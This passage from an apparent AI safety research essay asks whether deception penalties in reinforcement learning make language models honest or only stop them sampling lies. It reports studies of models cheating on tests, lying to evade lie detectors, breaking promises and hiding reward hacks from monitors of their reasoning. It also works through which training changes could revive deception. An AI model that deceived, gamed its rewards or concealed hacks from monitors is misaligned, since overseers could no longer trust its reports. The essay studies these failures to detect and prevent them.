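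Bottman and Oblomkov's results also point to the incentive. They tested seven combinations of model and task, with tasks that included finding bugs in code and answering school mathematics questions. When honest attempts initially earned more reward than the alternative, no run ended with honesty collapsed. Behaviour could still move against the incentive for a while, as in two code models that earned 25% more reward for honesty than for bluffing. Their honesty first fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

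Wong and colleagues extended the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the rates of cheating changed little. This is hard to explain if runs stay honest only because they have not yet happened to sample a successful cheat. If 60% of runs start to cheat within 400 steps and the chance stays constant, about 60% of the rest should start in the next 400, bringing the total to 84%. The chance that a run would start to cheat probably fell as training went on, either because the model tried cheating less often, as exploration collapse would predict, or because it became so good at the problems that cheating gained it little.

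The measure might also miss some cheating. Wong and colleagues classify a run as cheating if responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or if the model's performance collapses. The model may therefore still have sampled some cheating responses in the 40% of runs that stayed honest by this measure.

### Rewarding lies directly

Cheating on code is only a proxy for lying. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. According to the assistant's log, the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer includes this, while the deceptive answer is that nothing unusual happened.

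A lie detector then helped determine which answers training favoured. The rewards, as given earlier, were 1 for the truth, 2 for a missed lie and −1 for a caught one. When the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers. DPO, which uses fixed pairs of answers, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

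GRPO's result is striking because the average lie got a lower reward than a truthful answer. If a detector catches 70% of lies, the average reward for a lie is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, compared with 1 for a truthful answer. Lying could get a higher reward than honesty only if the model found lies that the detector was likely to miss. GRPO can find such lies because it tries several answers to each question.

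Models trained with DPO lied at a rate close to the share of pairs in which the lie was labelled as preferred. In Cundy and Gleave's scheme, an undetected lie is labelled as preferred 73% of the time and a detected one 5%, so with 70% detection, the lie is preferred in about 25% of pairs. The models seem to have learned roughly how often lies were preferred, but not which lies succeeded.

#### Is exploration the cause?

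Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to exploration, which is plausible because both methods started from the same labelled answers. But the methods differ in other ways:

- GRPO used a separate reward model, trained on the labels to score new answers. Some of the lying may have come from errors in those scores. A more powerful reward model with access to the true rewards generally led to more deception, however, so such errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.
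- GRPO aims for the highest score it can find, while DPO fits the preferences in its data. Even with the same answers to learn from, the two could settle on different rates of lying.
- Changing the strength of the KL penalty had a large effect on GRPO but no significant effect on DPO.

Running DPO on pairs sampled from the current model would help isolate the effect of exploration, because only the source of the answers would change.

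Even if exploration is the main cause, the DPO result is not an example of exploration collapse, in which a penalty makes lying too rare to sample. The DPO models would have stayed mostly honest because they could not try out new lies during training. Lying was probably common at the start of GRPO training, because the starting model had learned from the preferred answers, about a quarter of which would be lies at 70% detection. The experiment shows how readily GRPO can increase lying when it has lies to reinforce, but not what happens when lies are very rare.

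The KL penalty is another explanation for continued honesty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, models told undetected lies in about 90% of answers when β, the weight on the KL penalty, was below 0.05. As β increased, deception fell towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave conclude that the KL penalty was partly responsible for the models' honesty in the 70% case.

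Honesty that persists after the deception penalty is removed could have the same cause as in the earlier case of a reset reference. To an outside observer, this would look like exploration collapse even if training still occasionally sampled lies.

### Do penalties affect behaviour outside training?

If a penalty only removes certain responses from the training samples, it might have little effect on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on the data with cheating examples. During reinforcement learning, they deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever the model cheated. All three penalties brought cheating below 20% on the number puzzles, and larger penalties reduced it further. The model also kept improving at solving the puzzles honestly.

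The researchers then tested the models, without further training, on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. As the penalty increased, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 0.38 to 0.15. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The model had learned to rewrite the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval it typically wrote code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. Penalizing one kind of cheating therefore also reduced another kind that was never directly penalized.

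This is evidence against a narrow version of exploration collapse, in which the penalty affects only responses sampled during training. It is consistent with the broader version, because penalizing one kind of cheating can also make related kinds rarer through shared parameters.

The reduction is also weak evidence of an honest disposition. Before this training, the model cheated in only 3% of its passing solutions on HumanEval. After training with even the most effective penalty, the rate was about five times that. The penalty seems to have limited the spread of cheating during reinforcement learning, but it did not make the model more honest than it was before.

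On the puzzles, a cheating response still earned a reward of 0.25 under the largest penalty, while a failed attempt earned 0. Cheating therefore remained the better option whenever the model could not find a solution, which may help explain why it did not disappear completely. Khalifa and colleagues kept each penalty in place until the end of training, so their results cannot show whether the lower cheating rates would have lasted without it.

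## What could bring deception back?

A model that no longer samples deceptive responses may start to sample them again if its training changes. Developers make many such changes for unrelated reasons, such as helping the model learn a task. A larger reward for deception can reinforce it, but only once deceptive responses appear. A prompt in which honesty has bad consequences can raise the probability of deception without further training.

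The calculations below use the same two deception rates as before. At 0.033%, the reporting assistant writes a deceptive report about once every 12 training steps. At 1.6 in 100 million, its first deceptive report comes after about 240,000 steps on average.

### Higher sampling temperature

Temperature (T) controls how randomly a model samples its tokens. The software divides every logit by T before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable, and one below 1 makes them less probable (*Let it Calm*, 2025). If a single choice decides between honesty and deception, this also divides the log-odds of deception by T.

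| Temperature | Deception rate if it is 0.033% at T = 1 | Deception rate if it is 1.6 in 100 million at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 in a million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1.0 | 0.033% | 1.6 in 100 million |
| 1.2 | 0.13% | 32 in 100 million |

Raising the temperature to 1.2 makes deception about four times as common in the first case and twenty times as common in the second, where the average wait falls from 240,000 steps to about 12,000. When deception depends on several unlikely choices, the higher temperature makes each of them more likely. If three choices each had a probability of 1%, each probability would rise to about 2.1%, making the whole sequence about ten times as likely.

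Experiments on reasoning tasks suggest that this gain does not last. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. At 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell to almost zero within about 100 steps, and learning stagnated. At 1.0, entropy started higher and the model learned more early on, but its entropy still fell eventually.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2. The lower temperature made early training unstable. The higher temperature gave lower rewards at first but then overtook the lower one, and it also worked better late in training. But they concluded that a higher temperature "merely delays the onset of entropy collapse". In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that entropy fell steadily at both high and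 low temperatures.

Wang, Li and colleagues offer an explanation in the same study. Reinforcing successful responses sampled at a high temperature raises entropy, but penalizing failed ones lowers it. Changing the temperature of all rollouts mixes the two effects. They therefore added only successful high-temperature responses, less than 2% of the samples, whenever entropy fell below a target. This kept entropy near the target. Once the deception penalty is removed, a deceptive report would count as successful, so this method could reinforce it.

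In the reporting example, continued entropy collapse could cancel the effect of a higher temperature. If the rate of deception at the ordinary temperature fell from 0.033% to 0.0066%, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 would only bring it back to 0.033%.

Raising the sampling temperature doesn't change a model's parameters. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) describes a more lasting change called policy reheating, which trains the model to produce the smoother distribution that a higher temperature would give. After reheating, an 8-billion-parameter model whose entropy had collapsed resumed training with higher entropy and went on to earn more reward. Reheating worked better than raising the rollout temperature. If it also smoothed the choice between honesty and deception, deceptive reports would become more common even at the ordinary temperature.

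### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds λ × entropy to the quantity that training maximizes, where λ sets its strength. It pulls the policy towards giving every option the same probability. In the two-response case with exact gradients and no KL penalty, the log-odds of deception then change at the rate

2p(1 − p) × (D − λ × log-odds)

where p is the probability of deception and D is the reward gap. At a deception rate of 0.033%, the log-odds are about −8. A bonus with λ at 0.01 therefore adds 0.08 to the reward gap of 0.5, and one with λ at 0.05 adds 0.40.

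Unlike the reward, the bonus can act before the model samples any deceptive report. Software can compute entropy over every token the model might have written next, so the bonus can raise the probability of "all" after "I reviewed" even if no rollout contains "I reviewed all". But the factor p(1 − p) makes this effect very weak when deception is rare. With λ at 0.01 and no deceptive rollouts, the odds of deception would take about 10,000 units of time to double from 0.033%. That is more than three times as long as the exact reward gradient takes to bring deception back to 5%.

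The effects of entropy bonuses are also hard to control. *Magistral* (2025) reports that, with the same bonus, a 3-billion-parameter model's entropy fell when the training data contained only mathematics but rose excessively when the data also included code. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that maximizing entropy directly made it explode and left the policy unstable. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a bonus coefficient of 0.1 made a model's outputs incoherent.

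Wang, Li and colleagues measured how these methods affect performance in mathematics by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several settings and averaging its scores on seven benchmarks. Their results table also includes looser upper clipping.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 51.6 |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.01 | 51.7 |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.03 | 51.1 |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.05 | 47.2 |
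| Upper clipping limit of 40% | 47.3 |
| Upper clipping limit of 50% | 46.7 |
| SCOPE-RL | 54.8 |

A developer would probably abandon the settings that lowered scores by four or five points, which limits how much exploration these methods are likely to restore in practice. But restoring exploration does not have to hurt task performance. A weak bonus did not lower scores here, and SCOPE-RL improved them while keeping entropy up.

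### Looser upper clipping

With the default clipping limit of 20%, a deceptive claim in a rewarded report would need about 28 batches to grow from 0.033% to 5%. With a limit of 40%, it would need about 15. This assumes that every batch contains the claim and that clipping is the only constraint.

In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that most of the tokens affected by clipping in the first ten training steps had low probabilities. A small absolute increase is enough to push a rare token past the upper limit. Loosening that limit, which gives such tokens more room to grow, slowed or reversed entropy collapse in their experiments. Loosening the lower limit made the collapse worse, because it let training suppress rare tokens in failed responses further.

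More selective methods have a similar effect. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, loosened the upper limit for unlikely tokens and tightened it for likely ones, and entropy rose steadily. *STARE* instead gives extra weight to the least likely tokens in high-scoring responses. Its analysis shows that even a slight increase in their weight can turn falling entropy into rising entropy. With this adjustment, 7-billion-parameter models trained stably for more than 5,000 steps.

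After the penalty is removed, a deceptive claim would be an unlikely token in a high-scoring response, so each of these methods would help it spread, but none would do much to produce the first deceptive report. Looser clipping also has little effect when the model is updated only once per batch, as *STARE* points out, because the probabilities have not yet moved far from those used for sampling.

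A limit of 40% lowered the average task score in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiments but gave Liu and colleagues their best validation results. Liu and colleagues started from a model that could already reason at length, and their final recipe combined looser clipping with a small KL penalty. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### More rollouts and new prompts

Taking more samples is the most direct way to find a rare response. Liu and colleagues increased the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 during part of their training. In the reporting example, this would halve the average wait for a deceptive report from 240,000 steps to 120,000, although finding one would still take the same number of rollouts on average. A lone deceptive report would also get a larger advantage, 5.57 instead of 3.87. But the puzzle experiments showed that spreading extra rollouts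 over more groups can help more than enlarging each group.

New prompts can shorten the wait much more, because the penalty may have had little effect on tasks outside the original training set. Suppose the developer adds a new kind of task that makes up one in twenty rollouts, and the assistant still deceives 1% of the time on these tasks. The average deception rate is then at least 0.05%, even if the assistant is always honest on other tasks. A deceptive report appears about every eight steps, and what the model learns from it can spread to the original tasks through shared parameters.

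A new set of prompts can also make the whole policy more random if the grader scores them unreliably. Clay and colleagues tested an extreme case by giving models random rewards. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 varied prompts, its entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high, but it remained low when they used only 100 mathematics prompts. A version of OLMo 3 showed a similar contrast. On varied prompts, its entropy rose sharply at around step 400, and its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following collapsed. On the narrow set, its entropy fell slightly and most of the damage was in mathematics.

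Random rewards on varied prompts could make rare deceptive responses more likely without favouring deception. A developer would probably notice a collapse this severe, but partly unreliable scores might have a milder effect that is easier to miss.

### Fine-tuning on outside data

Fine-tuning on text from another source can raise the probability of a response that the model never samples on its own. Even data that contains no misconduct can weaken earlier suppression. He et al. tested this in GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, after using several methods to suppress its trained habit of following planted hints. They measured cheating as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without a hint but changed to the wrong answer suggested by the hint when it was present.

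| Method of suppression | Cheating after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| Modified GRPO | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The unrelated examples roughly doubled the cheating rate after each method. Before it was trained to cheat, the model had followed hints on 26.1% of such questions, so the unrelated data may have moved it partway back to its earlier behaviour. Suppression was most durable with the modified GRPO, which starts some rollouts from partly written cheating responses.

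Unrelated data did not always have this effect. When He and colleagues suppressed a broader tendency to give harmful answers, the same reasoning examples barely changed the result. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, cheating rose only from 3.9% to 4.5% after supervised suppression. In all these cases, cheating was still detectable before the extra data was added, so the experiments do not show that unrelated text can revive a behaviour the model no longer samples during training.

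Data that contains the behaviour is a clearer risk. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, data with about 1.2% cheating examples was enough to prepare some models to learn cheating in later reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning towards a goal that conflicts with honesty does not always increase deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a deception rate of 51% in a model that had an incentive to deceive. Further training in favour of the business goal raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Training in favour of honesty lowered it to 40% in one version of the experiment. The model already had many examples of its own deception to learn from, so the result is little evidence about a model that hardly ever deceives.

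### Rewards for small steps

A grader can gradually lead a model towards deception if each step in that direction gets a slightly higher reward. Clay and colleagues' partial credit for near misses worked this way, although it did not restore an answer that earlier training had suppressed.

In the earlier example, a deception requires three choices with a probability of 1% each, so the complete deception has a probability of one in a million and takes about 3,900 training steps on average to appear. It can appear sooner if the first choice, a false claim of a full review, already earns slightly more than an honest report. The assistant samples that claim two or three times in every step, so training can make it common, and the assistant then has many more chances to leave out the list of skipped files as well.

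The extra rewards can be small, because their size has little effect in GRPO when the other reports in a group score the same. A grader that scores confident reports slightly higher could therefore let deception return.

### When better task learning reopens deception

Developers restore exploration because a model that keeps giving similar answers stops improving. Liu and colleagues combined several of the changes described above, training on five kinds of task at a temperature of 1.2, with an upper clipping limit of 40% and sixteen responses to each of 256 prompts per step. Their model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

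Suppose a developer applied the same temperature and number of rollouts to the reporting assistant after removing the penalty. At a starting rate of 1.6 in 100 million, the first deceptive report would take about 760 steps on average to appear, compared with 240,000 in the original setup. At a starting rate of 0.033%, each step would contain about five deceptive reports. The changes to temperature and rollouts are unrelated to honesty, and a developer who saw the task scores improve would have little reason to undo them.

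Methods that help a model discover better answers cannot distinguish them from more rewarding deceptions, because both appear as unusual responses with high scores. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gives an example from a simple game in which the agent could take a forbidden shortcut. When the prompt encouraged exploration, the model encountered the high-reward shortcut and then settled on the same unsafe policy as with the ordinary prompt.

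The risk comes from widening the search after the deception penalty has gone. If the developer does so while the penalty is still in force, the same methods produce more deceptive reports for the penalty to act on. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 would then help push deception below the level that ordinary sampling could reach.

### A larger training reward for deception

Raised stakes can mean that deception earns more reward during training. This could happen by accident. If a developer increases the reward for finishing a task, and the grader accepts false claims of completion, the reward for those claims rises too.

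As long as every rollout is honest, raising the score of a deceptive report from 1.5 to 150 would not change the training data.

Under GRPO, the larger reward would hardly change the effect of the first deceptive rollout either, unless the honest reports in its group differed in quality. In the earlier group, where the honest reports scored 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, raising the deceptive report's score from 1.5 to 3.0 would raise its advantage from 1.13 to 3.0, still below the maximum of 3.87.

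#### When the reward outweighs an honest reference

With a KL penalty, a larger reward can change which policy is best. If the model can give only one honest response or one deceptive response, the best policy's log-odds of deceiving are the reference model's log-odds plus D ÷ β, where D is the reward for deceiving minus the reward for honesty and β is the weight of the KL penalty.

Suppose the developer resets the reference to the best policy under the deception penalty. The original model deceived 5% of the time, so its log-odds of deception were −2.94. The penalty made the reward gap −1.5, which with β at 0.1 subtracted 15 from the log-odds. The new reference therefore has log-odds of −17.94, or a deception rate of 1.6 in 100 million.

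Deception becomes the likelier response when the log-odds rise above zero:

−17.94 + D ÷ 0.1 > 0

D > 1.79

At a gap of 2.0, the log-odds are −17.94 + 20 = 2.06, which is a deception rate of 89%. The best policy has the same rate with the original reference and a gap of 0.5. The first 1.5 of the larger gap cancels the effect of the penalty stored in the reference, and the remaining 0.5 has its usual effect.

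| Reward gap without the penalty | Best policy's deception rate if the reference deceives 1.6 times in 100 million | Best policy's deception rate if the reference deceives 0.033% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 in a million | 4.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.035% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 2.0 | 89% | over 99.9% |

Deception would return abruptly as the gap grows. With the more honest reference, deception would still be very rare if the gap rose from 0.5 to 1.0, but raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 would make deception the usual response. Sampled training could more plausibly produce a reference that deceives 0.033% of the time, and for that reference the threshold is only 0.80.

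The strength of the KL penalty matters just as much. Liu and colleagues reset their reference periodically, as in this example, but set β to 0.0001. With a reference that deceives 0.033% of the time, the threshold would be about 0.0008, so almost any extra reward for deception would outweigh the reference.

These thresholds apply to methods such as Dr. GRPO that use the size of the reward directly. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards but not the KL penalty. As a result, with two possible responses and groups of sixteen, any positive reward gap has the same average effect as an unscaled gap of at least 1.9. This is above the threshold of 1.79, so even the original gap of 0.5 would eventually outweigh the reset reference once deceptive reports appeared. A reset reference therefore protects honesty much less under standard GRPO than the formula for the best policy suggests.

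The model also does not move towards a new best policy straight away. At a gap of 2.0, a model that deceives 1.6 times in 100 million needs about 240,000 steps to sample its first deceptive report. With Dr. GRPO and the reset reference, the assistant would become mostly deceptive only if the reward rose above the threshold and training sampled deception often enough to learn from it.

### Stakes described in the prompt

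Stakes can also mean what someone would lose by being honest in the prompt's scenario, such as money or a job. A model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so changing these stakes can make the model more deceptive immediately, without any parameter update.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and crediting the colleague means losing a raise. The researchers varied the cost of honesty from $1,000 to $100,000 while keeping the situation the same. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

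When the open models had to answer immediately, honesty was the more likely choice about 80% of the time, but its probability tended to fall as the loss from being honest grew. Asking the models to reason first made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased honesty further. Deceptive answers were also less stable. Rewording the dilemma or sampling another answer changed them to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

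The study measured which option a model recommended to someone else. Advising someone to stay silent about a colleague's work does not mislead the person who asked, so it is not a deceptive response in the sense used here. A model might advise others to deceive under pressure without doing so itself, or the other way round.

Some kinds of pressure appear to increase cheating more than others. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether models cheated on tasks under different conditions. Among the three models that cheated at all, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat to shut the model down left it nearly unchanged at 67%. A cue suggesting oversight reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75% but had little effect on the other two models. The researchers chose these comparisons after seeing their main results, so the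 differences need confirmation.

In the study, failure and criticism multiplied the odds of cheating by an estimated 4.33. If repeated failure had the same relative effect on the reporting assistant, its deception rate would rise from 0.033% to about 0.14%, which would not bring deception back by itself. Reaching even 1% would require the odds to rise about thirtyfold. However, multipliers measured in models that often cheat may not apply to a model that almost never does, and a prompt unlike anything in training could have a much larger effect.

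Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares ratings of how much was at stake with the behaviour of Llama-3.3-70B. In two datasets, the model deceived more when the stakes were rated higher. In another, where it could report that someone had broken a rule, it was more likely to do so when the violation was larger. The researchers did not vary the stakes alone, and they describe the relationship as very unclear.

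Models also deceive when they can gain from it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models made public promises in games and could then break them for their own benefit. Overall lying rates differed by less than 3.3 percentage points between groups of three and five players. Most models that broke promises showed no sign in their written reasoning that they recognized they were doing so. This kind of deception doesn't require an elaborate plan, so it could be easier to sample than deception that depends on several unlikely choices.

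Stakes in the prompt can also affect later training. If a developer adds high-pressure tasks after removing the penalty, the model may sample deception on those tasks and earn a higher reward for it. Deception that began as a response to the prompt could then spread to ordinary tasks.

### How much difference does volume make?

A widely used assistant writes far more responses than it samples in training. At a deception rate of 1.6 in 100 million, 100 million responses contain one or two deceptive ones on average, with about a 20% chance of none. At a rate of 0.033%, they would contain about 33,000. These can harm the people who read them even if training never samples deception again.

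Using a model does not normally change its parameters, so its responses affect later training only if the developer trains on them. One or two deceptive responses among 100 million would have almost no influence if the developer used all 100 million. But developers usually select the best responses, which can increase the proportion that are deceptive.

Suppose the developer scores all 100 million reports with the task grader and fine-tunes the assistant on the best 10,000. Every honest report scores 1.0 and every deceptive one scores 1.5, so deceptive reports are selected first. At the lower rate, this raises the share of deceptive reports from 1.6 in 100 million to about 1.6 in 10,000. At the higher rate, deceptive reports more than fill the set, so the assistant would learn only from deception.

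## How can an honest disposition be told apart from a lack of sampling?

An assistant assigns a low probability to deceptive reports on the training prompts whether it has an honest disposition or its honesty results from exploration collapse. Collecting more reports on those prompts therefore cannot show which explanation is correct.

The explanations make different predictions when conditions change. Testing the model on new prompts, without changing its parameters, shows how it behaves in situations the penalty never covered. Training it further can show how much rewarded deception it takes to make it deceptive again.

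| Change | Honest disposition | Exploration collapse | Deception that the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Honesty holds, even on tasks where the model used to deceive | Honesty holds only as far as the suppression has spread | A different check finds deception on old and new prompts |
| Higher stakes in the prompt | Little change | Deception may rise, because the penalty acted at ordinary stakes | The recorded rate stays low while the missed kind may rise |
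| A forced deceptive opening | The model corrects the false claim | The model continues much as it did before the penalty | The model continues in a misleading way that the check accepts |
| Ordinary further training | Honesty lasts, at least for a long time | Honesty lasts until training samples enough deception | Recorded honesty lasts |
| Further training with deceptive rollouts added | Deception returns more slowly than in a never-penalized model with the same starting rate | Deception returns as fast as in that model | Training strengthens the missed kind as well, and the check records only part of the rise |

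Passing any single test in the table proves little, because a penalty could have suppressed deception widely enough for an assistant to pass it.

### Was deception really missing from training?

The developer can start by counting the deceptive rollouts in the training log. Suppose training continues for 2,000 steps, or 512,000 rollouts, after the penalty is removed. At a deception rate of 0.033%, about 170 of those rollouts would be deceptive, and most would be the only deceptive one in their group. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle games, models had an even chance of learning a rare action after 35 successful groups, and 170 is nearly five times that number. If the assistant stayed honest anyway, a lack of sampling would be a poor explanation. A KL penalty, honest reports that score just as well, or an honest disposition would be more likely.

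If the log contains no deceptive reports, the rate of deceptive reports is probably below 6 in a million. (When an event does not occur in N independent trials, 3 ÷ N is an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on its probability.) Ruling out a rate of 1.6 in 100 million this way would take about 190 million reports.

Researchers can also write out a deceptive report and calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of a whole report means little on its own, because a 400-token report with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token typically has a probability of about 1 in 10^52, whether or not it is honest. Researchers can learn more by comparing the probabilities of two reports that differ only in the claim, such as "I reviewed all twenty files" and "I reviewed twelve of the twenty files".

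Even this comparison can make deception look rarer than it is. If a model could make the same false claim in a hundred ways, each with a probability of one in a million, the total probability would be one in 10,000. The reasoning that the model writes before its report also affects the rate. If one reasoning text in 10,000 contains a plan to overstate the work, and half of those plans lead to a deceptive report, the overall rate is one in 20,000, even when a deceptive report is almost impossible after typical reasoning.

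Importance sampling can estimate the total more efficiently. Researchers draw reports from an altered copy of the model that deceives more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of (1 if the report is deceptive, otherwise 0) × π(y) ÷ q(y)

Here π(y) is the probability of report y under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the copy. If the copy deceives half the time and is otherwise identical, 1,000 of its reports are enough to estimate the original's rate of deception with a standard error of about 3% of that rate. Ordinary sampling from the original would need about 60 billion reports to estimate a rate of 1.6 in 100 million as precisely.

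Real copies also differ from the original in other ways. If the copy makes each of 400 tokens 1% less likely, the correction changes by a factor of more than 50, so a few unusual reports can dominate the average. The estimate also omits any kind of deception that the copy never writes.

A low estimate of the probability of deception on the training prompts does not favour either explanation, because exploration collapse and an honest disposition both require deception to be rare there. A high estimate counts against exploration collapse if the model has still stayed honest through a long run.

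### Honesty on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers who test a model on new tasks should compare it with the model from before the penalty. If the earlier model never deceived when summarizing test results, honest summaries afterwards are no evidence that the penalty changed anything. The most informative tasks are very different from the penalized ones and often led the earlier model to deceive. Similar tasks are less useful, because Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties on one kind of cheating also reduced another kind on other benchmarks. Researchers should also vary the stakes, since a prompt that makes honesty more disadvantageous can change a model's answer without any training.

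Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) show how misleading tests can be when they are close to the training tasks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which the assistant answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was a lie, and the assistant replies truthfully. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes in the on-policy version and answers it had never given in the off-policy version. The questions and format were the same.

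Both versions performed well on questions like those in training. The researchers then had the models act as tutors with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address, and asked whether they had one. The off-policy model scored near the maximum for admitting the goal, while the on-policy model scored much lower.

A GRPO penalty also acts only on responses the model has written. If the same pattern holds for GRPO, the penalty could produce an assistant that passes honesty tests on familiar tasks but fails them elsewhere. However, the experiment used supervised training on one model, mostly with a single random seed, and it taught the model to admit false statements rather than to avoid them.

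These two kinds of honesty can conflict. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, the off-policy version, which was better at admitting falsehoods, gave wrong answers 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the on-policy version. A test of the assistant's honesty should examine its original reports as well as its answers to later questions about them.

Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain why off-policy training transferred better. One possibility was that the model was too confident in its own mistakes to learn from admitting them. They tested this with two sets of mistakes. On average, the model had given the mistakes in one set in 13% of its answers and those in the other in 65%. Both sets led to nearly the same score on the hidden-goal test.

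### Continuing from a deceptive opening

Researchers can write the beginning of a deceptive report and let the assistant finish it. For example, they could start with "I reviewed all twenty files and found" when the assistant opened only twelve. An assistant with an honest disposition should correct the claim. If the penalty only made such openings rare, the assistant should finish the report much as it would have before the penalty.

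This test can reveal behaviour that ordinary sampling would almost never show, but its results are ambiguous. Language models learn to continue text consistently, so even a generally honest model might follow one false claim with another. A model that corrects the false claim, on the other hand, might have learned only a narrow habit. For example, the modified GRPO from He and colleagues, which starts some rollouts partway through stored misbehaviour, could teach a model to recover from familiar openings without making it more honest in general.

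Chaurasia and colleagues found that the test separates models only when they are under enough pressure not to admit mistakes. They inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, then asked the model whether it had been truthful. Without further instructions, even the original GPT-4.1 readily admitted that wrong answers were wrong. When told to defend the answer, the original model failed the test, but the two fine-tuned versions did not. When told to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, the off-policy version admitted fault 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The difference was only 5 points for the on-policy version, about the same as for the original model.

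A developer who tried only the version without instructions would have concluded that all three models were equally honest. A developer testing the reporting assistant should therefore apply increasing pressure and give the same openings to the model as it was before the penalty.

### What internal probes can show

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a model's behaviour or knowledge from its internal activations. After Bottman and Oblomkov's models had learned to bluff, their classifier could still identify which conclusions followed. A probe that detects whether the assistant has information about the skipped files would therefore not show whether the assistant will mention them.

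A more relevant probe would be trained to detect the activations that came just before deceptive reports in the earlier model. If it still responds strongly in the penalized model, the penalty may have blocked the false claim but left much of the process behind it intact. If it no longer responds, that process may be gone, or the penalty might have changed the activations so much that the probe no longer works. Researchers would need new deceptive reports to test the probe again, and an almost always honest model rarely produces them. They could obtain some by forcing the opening words of a report, but the activations may then differ from those that precede natural deception.

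Researchers could also adapt Schulz's linear approximation, which predicted which of two copies would learn faster, to estimate how much rewarding one deceptive report would raise the probability of deception on other prompts. This would preview the effect of further training with little compute, but the approximation becomes less reliable as training moves the parameters further.

### Finding deception that the check misses

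Every test so far depends on recognizing deception. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to the new model's safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related failure in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts the developer did not intend) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

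Under the penalty, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The penalty therefore seemed to work if judged by the reasoning alone. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

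In a comparable run without the pressure on the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention it less. These figures do not measure deception directly, because an unmentioned shortcut does not always mislead a reader. But they do show that the measured form of a behaviour can decline while the behaviour itself becomes more common.

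To look for the same problem in the reporting assistant, the developer needs a second check that was not used in training. Suppose the original check finds no deceptive reports in 10,000, but reviewers who compare 300 reports with the full logs find that 12 are misleading. The real rate is then about 4%, so there is no lasting honesty to explain. The original check covers false claims, and the reviewers should also look for misleading omissions and vague wording.

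### Forced exploration in animals and people

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with behaviour that outlasts its original cause. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows how learning from experience can produce the hot stove effect, in which a learner avoids an option after a bad early experience and so never finds out that it is better than it seemed. This avoidance can look like a trait such as risk aversion, although it comes from which options the learner tries. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that try an unpromising option less often but do not abandon it.

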